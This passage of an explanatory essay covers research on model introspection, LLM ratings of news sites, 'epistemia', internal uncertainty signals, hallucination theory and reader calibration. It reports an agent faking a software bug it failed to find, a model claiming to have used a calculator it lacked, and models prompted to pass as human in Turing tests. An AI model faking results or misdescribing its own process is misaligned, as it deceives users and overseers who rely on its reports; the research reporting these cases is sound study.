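The lens also picked up reactions that didn't appear in the text. The researchers wrote the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's reply so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected, for example on animal welfare and food costs. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen.

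These results may help explain Haiku's account of its addition. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps worked worst for number words, which showed up only weakly in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the patterns it can report, in which case it would have to describe a sum from general knowledge. Or the lens may be poor at detecting numbers. The lens did show 21, 42 and 49 in that order when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, so at least some intermediate results are in a form that the model could report.

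Gurnee and colleagues also list differences from the brain. In the theory, the workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through repeated loops, whereas a model passes it forward through its layers once for each token. They found no clearly separate specialised processes in the model, and it is uncertain whether concepts compete to enter its workspace as they are thought to in the brain. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

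Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the study was still changing as they discussed it with Lindsey, partly because of their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, concludes that the findings don't settle the question.

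### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

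Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way. As evidence, they noted that observers who were only told about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. Haiku's explanation of its sum is also what an observer would guess from the question and the answer. The planted-hint study resembles the stocking experiment because in both, researchers knew of an influence that the explanations left out.

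It would therefore be unfair to compare models with an ideal person who always knows their own reasons. But people describe their reasoning much more accurately when they solve a problem in deliberate steps. Someone who says they carried the 1 usually did, because they learned the procedure and its description together and were aware of the 1 while they were adding. Haiku could give the same description without ever having used the procedure. It could also describe using a calculator it didn't have. A person might lie about using one, but would be unlikely to believe the lie a moment later.

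Training can bring a model's explanations and its behaviour closer together. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections on how to act honestly. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. Haiku's average score, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training had never rewarded honest reports. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22. What the model had learned to say about honesty had become part of how it produced its reports. Nobody has shown that this kind of training would make a model describe its arithmetic accurately.

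## How models arrive at judgements and signal uncertainty

Researchers could compare Haiku's account of its addition with the steps they had traced. When a model judges whether a news site is trustworthy, they have less evidence, mostly the model's verdicts and the reasons it gives. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue from such evidence that models imitate judgement without judging and have no internal signal of uncertainty. The claim about imitation goes further than their data support, and research on models' internal states contradicts the claim about uncertainty.

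### Rating 2,286 news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations whose experts rate news sites by explicit rules. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers gave each model the text of a site's homepage and, without defining reliability, asked it to classify the site as reliable or unreliable, place it on a political scale and list keywords.

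NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with it on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, with GPT-4o mini calling 32 per cent of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 916 of the same sites, and the models often agreed with it more than 90 per cent of the time when it judged a site's credibility low or high. The models had only two labels to choose from, and neither quite fitted a medium-credibility site. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of these sites unreliable, while Gemini divided them more evenly.

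Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. NewsGuard considers who owns a site and how it corrects mistakes, which a homepage may not show, and the models had to use their own idea of reliability. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) reports that automated judges calibrated to experts' reasoning beat uncalibrated leading models on every measure of source quality in a test on news. Experts don't fully agree with one another either, and those in Goldfarb's study had an agreement of 0.72 when rating neutrality, where 1 would be perfect.

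Among the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models labelled right-leaning ones unreliable more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that the cause is vocabulary rather than political preference. Legitimate right-leaning sites may share some words with conspiracy sites, and the models may have learned to associate those words with misinformation. That would be a clear case of judging by words, but they didn't test this explanation. The right-leaning sites might also have been closer to NewsGuard's cut-off, which comparing only the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" wouldn't show.

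### The same task for fifty people

Loru and colleagues then had people and a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, follow much the same procedure. Gemini, which was not one of the six models, chose and ranked five of six criteria, such as factual accuracy and professional writing. It then downloaded a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion in a separate step and combined the scores into a verdict. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking worked in a web browser, each rating six Italian sites in a session of 15 to 20 minutes. Some sites blocked the software, so the comparison covers only 27 sites.

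Gemini rejected every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable and many that NewsGuard considers reliable. People's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. Gemini also rejected 77 per cent of the sites that people called reliable.

Both people and Gemini nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently put transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, whereas people often put it last or left it out, and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

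Loru and colleagues conclude that people reason about content and context, while models rely on statistical associations. The results of this experiment fit that conclusion poorly. The researchers point out that professional fact-checkers look into who is behind a site, and the model chose this criterion, while people chose criteria about how a site sounds. The researchers base their account of human deliberation on earlier psychological work. They didn't measure deliberation in these participants, whose verdicts were no better than guessing by NewsGuard's standard.

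*What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi's Scientific American article for general readers, describes the fifty people and six models as taking part in the same experiment. It says the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while people considered facts, past events and their own experience. In the published study, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same task as the people, and the procedure required people to give ratings and a yes-or-no verdict but did not require written reasons.

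### Did the models judge by words?

The models' keywords are some of the evidence for this claim. For unreliable sites, the models gave reasons such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the words they picked out from the homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable sites, they gave terms such as "evidence-based" and "local news". The keywords that summarised the sites' content overlapped a good deal between the two groups, so reliable and unreliable sites seem to cover similar topics in different ways.

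But an expert who had carefully investigated a conspiracy site would also write "conspiracy". The models produced these keywords along with their verdicts, and Haiku's explanation of its sum shows that a model's stated reasons may not match the steps it took. Loru and colleagues themselves call the keywords indirect evidence.

A stronger result comes from a test in which the models received only a site's web address. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by the F1 score:

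F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For finding reliable sites, precision is the share of sites called reliable that are reliable, and recall is the share of reliable sites found. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. For comparison, calling every site reliable would score 0.68 on the reliable sites.

GPT-4o mini therefore gained almost nothing from the page, and must have relied mostly on what it had learned about these sites in training. People would call this a site's reputation, and they would also use it if asked about a famous newspaper. The models may also have learned some of the published expert ratings. The test shows that they could reach most of their verdicts without examining the page. That is a real concern for anyone who expects them to examine it, but it isn't evidence that they matched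 words without regard to meaning.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. They could remove a site's name and rewrite accurate reports in a lurid style, or rewrite false claims in sober prose. If the models' verdicts depended on the style regardless of the facts, the case that they rely on word associations would be much stronger.

### Seven differences and epistemia

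In a December 2025 paper, Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages and describe a difference between people and models at each.

| Difference | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and a social situation | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive sense of physics and other minds | Use statistical associations between words |
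| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what might have happened instead | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Monitor their uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Have no such monitor and must always produce an output |
| Value | Make judgements that matter to them and have consequences | Predict probable text |

Some of these differences, such as splitting text into tokens, follow from how models work. But the researchers infer too much from the splitting when they warn that "therapist" could become "the rapist". Later layers combine tokens, so an awkward split doesn't determine how the model finally represents the word.

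Other rows contain empirical claims. For causality, the paper cites experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. This is evidence that models rely on familiar associations, but researchers would need to give people the same unfamiliar problems to establish that people differ. The row on metacognition confuses producing tokens with giving an answer. A model must produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know".

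Quattrociocchi and his co-authors call the overall result epistemia, in which plausible language substitutes for evaluating claims. A user receives a finished answer and feels they know something without having judged it. The researchers distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, because they think a language model has no beliefs that could deserve trust.

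They also say that epistemia "persists even when systems are factually accurate". Suppose two people correctly believe a medicine is safe. One has read the trials, and the other has read a fluent paragraph from a chatbot. The second would have accepted an equally fluent paragraph saying the opposite. *Epistemia in the classroom* (Bini and Quattrociocchi, 2026) applies this to education, where a well-written essay used to count as evidence that a student understood the subject. It proposes that schools look for such evidence in how students question texts rather than in how they produce them.

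Error rates can't confirm or refute epistemia, because a correct answer doesn't count against it. It is also unclear where the problem lies. The December paper calls it architectural, not a psychological quirk, while the Scientific American article calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. Better habits could correct a flaw in interpretation, whatever happens inside the model. If the problem comes from the architecture, the argument depends on what models can represent, which researchers can measure.

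### Signs of uncertainty inside models

Every decoder computes a probability for each possible next token. A model that gives one date a probability of 99 per cent is in a measurably different state from one that spreads its probability evenly over every date in the year. This counts against the December paper's claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that an "I'm not sure" is only a form of words with no confidence signal behind it. The question is whether an answer with a higher probability is more likely to be correct.

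A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers given with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 should be correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. Kadavath's group also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where they were less well calibrated.

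Multiple-choice questions also make a model's confidence easy to measure. In ordinary prose, "Paris" may have a low probability because the model is unsure of the city, or because "the French capital" would fit equally well.

Asking the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer does not show. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The differing dates suggest that the model had no stable answer. Researchers use such inconsistencies to detect false statements, though the method misses any mistake that a model makes every time.

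Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can stop it from answering a question. These features represent being unable to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question, but features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered because the familiar-name features suppressed the default ones. For "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers had made up, the default features stayed active and Haiku declined. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, Haiku said that Batkin played chess.

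*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports a similar finding in Gemma 2 2B, where patterns in the model's internal states indicate whether it recognises, say, an athlete or a film. Strengthening one pattern made the model refuse questions about people it had facts about. Strengthening another made it invent facts about unknown names when it would otherwise have refused. These patterns therefore help control whether the model answers, rather than merely correlating with its uncertainty.

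But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to lift the block on answering, although Haiku had no correct title to give. A signal that works well for invented athletes can therefore fail when someone asks an obscure question about a well-known person.

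### True and false continuations

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also claim that a model distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which each token leads to others with certain probabilities and nothing directs the walk towards the truth. The Scientific American article goes further and says that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place".

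Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, but a network may still learn something related to truth in order to predict text. Laubrock's probes identified true statements from his models' internal states, so those states must have contained something related to truth, even though some of the models didn't use this information in their answers. However, a probe that works on one set of statements may also have picked up something specific to that set, such as familiar pairs of words, and would then fail on other questions.

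Both claims are true in a weaker form. Models contain information about whether they can answer a question correctly and whether a statement is true, but this information is incomplete, varies with the kind of question and doesn't always affect the answer. People's sense of being unsure is also fallible. Nobody has shown that this information works like a person's feeling of doubt, but it wouldn't have to in order to help someone decide whether to rely on an answer.

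### Why prediction produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues explain how a model can have information about its uncertainty and still state falsehoods. Their argument starts with pretraining and would apply even if all the training text were true.

They compare writing a statement with an easier task, recognising whether a statement is valid. Take a collection in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors. The model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of possible valid statements, then

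share of errors the model writes ≥ 2 × share it sorts wrongly − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

Suppose each statement gives a person's birthday. The model has learned 80 per cent of the birthdays and, for the other 20 per cent, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The true dates for that 20 per cent fall just below the cut-off, so the model sorts them wrongly, but it sorts everything else correctly. Since true statements make up half the collection, it gets 10 per cent of the whole collection wrong. Here δ is zero, and V/E is 1/364, or about 0.3 per cent, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When this model writes about birthdays, at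 least 2 × 10 − 0.3 = 19.7 per cent of its statements will be false.

This fits an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. We can estimate how many facts are missing from the text from the number that appear only once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who sees many species just once on a walk has probably missed many others.

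The December paper cites Kalai and Vempala when it describes false statements as a structural consequence of predicting tokens, but their theorem covers only base models and arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. They say that further training may reduce the errors. They find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of books and articles. So something else must explain most invented references. The birthday argument also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

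*The System Hallucination Scale* describes another group's proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would presumably count as one too, even though a model that gave only that reply would never write a falsehood. The proof shows that no model can know everything, but a model can lack knowledge without making things up.

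### Scores that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 60 of the answers on a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The cautious model declines the other 40 and scores 60, while the guessing model picks options at random, gets about a quarter of the 40 right, and scores about 70.

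| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

The usual scoring puts the guessing model ten points ahead, although it has no more knowledge than the other and gave 30 false answers. This scoring rewards guessing even when the question is a stranger's birthday, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit and "I don't know" never earns any.

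If a wrong answer costs c points and the chance of being right is p, the expected score from guessing is

p − c × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, guessing without a penalty for wrong answers raises the expected score whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only if p is above 50 per cent, and with a penalty of three points, only if p is above 75 per cent. A model can respond sensibly to a penalty only if it has a usable estimate of p, so calibration matters in practice. A model that overestimates p will still guess too often.

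*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. It describes a similar problem in preference training, where people comparing responses often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences can also reduce some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

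They propose changing how the main tests are scored. They argue that adding a few special tests for false statements would achieve little as long as developers compete on scores that reward guessing. This is an argument about incentives, and they don't present an experiment showing that new scoring makes a model more cautious. Developers may also have other reasons to discourage "I don't know", since users may prefer an assistant that answers. But the argument explains DeepSeek-V3's behaviour better than a complete lack of internal signals of uncertainty would. In training, naming a date never scored worse than declining, so a model can give a date even when told to answer only if it knows.

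### A reply to the comparison

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that plausible text can take the place of judgement, and that a model has no purposes and bears no responsibility for what it produces. But they object that the December paper compares a person who has a body, a life history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the search systems, interfaces and reviewers that usually surround it. They argue that much of the difference between the two comes from this choice of comparison.

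They also question whether the seven stages correspond at all. Splitting text into tokens is a technical step in producing text, much as moving a pen is a technical step in writing a legal argument, and nobody would call the pen's movement an inferior form of legal interpretation. In their view, whether the text deserves to be believed depends on what people then do with it.

Cabitza and Colombo point out that people are often overconfident, mistake correlation for cause and fail to withhold judgement. Science and journalism are reliable largely because of written records, replication, criticism and people whose job is to find mistakes. The experiment by Loru and colleagues illustrates this, although Cabitza and Colombo don't use it this way. Fifty people with a few minutes per site did no better than guessing, while NewsGuard's experts follow an explicit procedure. The person in the seven-stage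 comparison is more like NewsGuard's experts than like any of those fifty people.

Cabitza and Colombo largely grant the December paper's claims about what happens inside models, including the lack of metacognition, and don't discuss the research on internal signals. Their reply is philosophical and contains no measurements. But if reliability comes from the whole procedure, the main question for someone deciding whether to use an answer is whether that procedure is reliable. A model without beliefs could contribute to a reliable procedure, just as a telescope contributes to astronomy without seeing anything.

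### What search, tools and checkable training change

The two groups disagree most about search and tools. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call them "partial mitigations" that may make epistemia worse, because answers become more persuasive while it remains unclear who is responsible for them. In a thought experiment, Cabitza and Colombo compare two doctors who use the same model. One asks it directly, and the other uses a system that retrieves passages from an approved guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources and requires the doctor to check and sign each claim. The second doctor can trace a claim to its source, even though the model itself is unchanged. However, a busy doctor might sign without reading.

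With search, a model can take a fact from a text in its context instead of recalling it. If the search finds a page with Kalai's birthday, it no longer matters that the date was rare in the training text, which caused the errors in the birthday example. If the search doesn't find the right page, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search.

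The system must also decide which pages to trust, the task Loru and colleagues studied. Their Gemini 2.0 Flash system could download pages and read articles, yet it agreed with NewsGuard less than the six models that saw only homepages. The two tests used different models, languages and sites, so the extra text probably didn't cause the lower agreement. Still, retrieving more text didn't guarantee a better judgement of the source.

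A tool can take over the part of a task that a model does badly. Haiku claimed to have used a calculator for the cosine of 23,423 when it had none. A real calculator would have computed the number, and the record would show whether the model had called it. The model could still enter the wrong figure or misreport the result, but a user could find either mistake in the record. A test that runs code likewise gives a result that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. A model alone has no contact with the world that could correct it, as the December paper says, but a system that runs its code and receives the error message has some.

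Training on checkable tasks builds such corrections into the model's parameters. A program rewards the right answer to a mathematics problem however the working is phrased, so training no longer favours text merely for being plausible. But if the program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, it encourages guessing, as the tests do. A developer could avoid this by deducting points for wrong answers. Often no program can check judgements about matters such as news sites or medical advice, so this training can help with them only indirectly, through skills or caution that carry over from checkable tasks.

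## How readers judge the reliability of fluent machine text

When no program can check an answer, the reader has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers can find signs of uncertainty in a model's internal states, but readers see only the text. They rely on cues that work fairly well with other people, mainly how fluently someone explains a subject and how sure they sound. These cues are weaker evidence of a language model's reliability, and in several experiments readers didn't adjust enough for the difference.

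### Why fluency is better evidence about a person

Someone who can explain clearly how vaccines work, and can answer questions about it, has usually studied the subject. Few people could sound like that without the knowledge, so a listener is right to count it as evidence. Its strength depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

odds after listening = odds before × P(fluent | knows) / P(fluent | doesn't know)

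Suppose the odds that a stranger knows about vaccines are 1 to 1. If 90 per cent of people who know the subject can explain it fluently, and 15 per cent of those who don't can do the same, a fluent explanation raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86 per cent. A model writes fluently almost every time, whether its answer is right or wrong. If 99 per cent of its right answers and 99 per cent of its wrong answers are fluent, a reader who starts with odds of 1 to 1 that an answer is right has the same odds after seeing that it is fluent.

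Capraro (2026) points out in *LLMorphism* that, until recently, open-ended, meaningful language came overwhelmingly from human speakers, and that people mostly recognise expertise through language, in lectures, diagnoses and legal arguments. He suggests that people use a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. His paper is an argument without new data, but it cites earlier findings that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are using a machine. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

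How easy a statement is to read can affect whether people believe it, even when the ease has nothing to do with the content. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true somewhat more often. A common explanation is that easily read statements feel familiar, and familiar statements are often true.

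A person's confidence is useful evidence that they are right. A colleague who is confidently wrong loses credibility, so most people have a reason to hedge when they are unsure. Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses, sometimes mistakenly. A model has no reputation to protect, and its training may have rewarded confident answers over hedged ones.

### Passing for a person

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran such a test on four systems in 1,023 games. In each game, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a system at the same time, then chose which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would choose the system as the person half the time.

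One prompt told the models to pass as human in a Turing test. Another also gave them a character to play. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes this character as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the model, rather than the person, as the human.

| Model | With the character | Without it |
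|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |

The judges chose GPT-4o as the human in 21 per cent of its games, about as often as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, at 23 per cent. Dolan reports that in a later experiment, 205 new participants had longer conversations of fifteen minutes, and even with this extra time, judges chose GPT-5 over the person 59 per cent of the time.

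In an earlier test by the same researchers, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to only one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and real people human only 67 per cent of the time. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the judges in this test could call every partner human.

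GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it was given the character, although its parameters stayed the same. Judges took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and a direct, informal tone as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Few people would look for those qualities in a medical adviser, so the test doesn't measure whether people believe what a model writes. It does show how little they can infer from style about what produced a text.

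Researchers may make a similar mistake when they use models to simulate groups of people. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that an agent can produce believable dialogue without being a sound model of how people make decisions.

Practice may help people recognise machine text. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds of the test, identified the models more accurately. Their 2025 study found no consistent effect of this kind, perhaps because the newer models left fewer clues.

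### The gap between a model's confidence and a reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well readers can judge individual answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to GPT-4o mini. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

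The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true".

To measure calibration, they grouped answers by level of confidence and calculated

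calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a probability of 90 per cent and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 50 per cent and gets 25 right, so its calibration error is 0. A reader who sees 100 equally smooth explanations might give every answer a probability of 85 per cent. Only 70 are right, so the reader's calibration error is 0.15, which is also the gap between reader and model.

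In the example, a reader who rated every answer at 70 per cent would have no calibration error but could not tell which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Counting ties as half, the model scores 0.74 and the reader 0.5.

The real results were not far from this. The last column shows what happened when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

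| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

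With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although each model's internal confidence scores separated them fairly well. Readers were clearly overconfident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o mini, partly because the model itself was somewhat underconfident.

The choice of questions may have made readers look worse at judging reliability. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included many hard questions. GPT-4o mini got 85 per cent of a larger set of trivia questions right but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident. But PaLM 2 did almost as well on the selected questions as on the full set, 50 per cent compared with 51, and readers' calibration error was largest for PaLM 2. Hard questions also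 don't explain why readers rated right and wrong answers so similarly.

The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after reading the model's and agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the model's answers. Real experts might do better, but the researchers didn't recruit any.

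### Longer explanations and more honest wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues asked the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, in explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words.

Readers believed answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and believed answers with no explanation least. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of quality, as people also do with one another's arguments.

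Stated confidence strongly affected readers' ratings. They gave the lowest ratings to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ratings to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began "I am sure". Readers therefore understood expressions of doubt and took them seriously, but the ordinary explanations contained too few that reflected the model's internal confidence.

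To estimate what better wording could achieve, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for internal confidence up to 65 per cent, "somewhat sure" up to 75 per cent and "sure" above that. On this subset, the calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and discrimination rose from 0.589 to 0.694.

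These numbers are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649. This would still be a clear improvement, but nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

The participants' own answers also didn't become more accurate. They got better at recognising doubtful answers but didn't know the right ones. The experiment didn't let them look answers up or ask an expert, as people can in practice.

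The method has drawbacks. The researchers had to query the model twice, once for the answer and its probability and again for the explanation, and they needed access to the probabilities. Asking a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons. In one physics question, a moving cart sticks to a stationary one, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by naming a wrong option as correct.

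Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities. People may prefer long, detailed explanations, so preference training teaches models to write more of them. Or, once a model has written an answer, text that supports it may be the most likely continuation. The researchers tested neither idea, and both could be right.

### Guessing what else a model can do

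People also have to decide which tasks to give a model, often after trying it on only a few others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks.

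For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that a BERT model could learn. The average probability it gave for a change of belief was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. It predicted, for example, that a right answer to a simple question about colour would hardly affect beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would lower them.

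This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who can't answer an easy question will probably fail a hard one too. But it misled people about Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. The model correctly answered an economics question about consumption and saving but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly identified what Hume considered the basis of morality but not which of two characters had clearly done something wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

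A more capable model can give a user worse results if the user misjudges what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a few tries, a user gives A only arithmetic questions, and A answers them all correctly. The same user sees B solve a multivariable problem and reasonably assumes it can do all three. If the user then asks B ten questions of each kind, B gets the ten single-variable questions wrong.

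To find out whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues calculated how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. If b is the probability a person assigns to an answer being right, a right answer earns b points and a wrong one earns α × (1 − b). The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. If α is 1, a user would rely on the model when its chance of being right is at least 50 per cent. If α is 99, the user would require 99 per cent.

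| Model | Score when 50% is enough | Score when 99% is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score when mistakes counted little and the worst when they counted heavily. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the differences in the last column, where mistakes count most, are tiny. Scores there depend almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would have given its wrong answers about a 62 per cent probability of being correct, compared with 61 per cent for Alpaca's. Part of this difference could be due to chance or prediction error, because the calculation used only 500 sampled pairs of questions and relied on BERT's predictions of people's beliefs.

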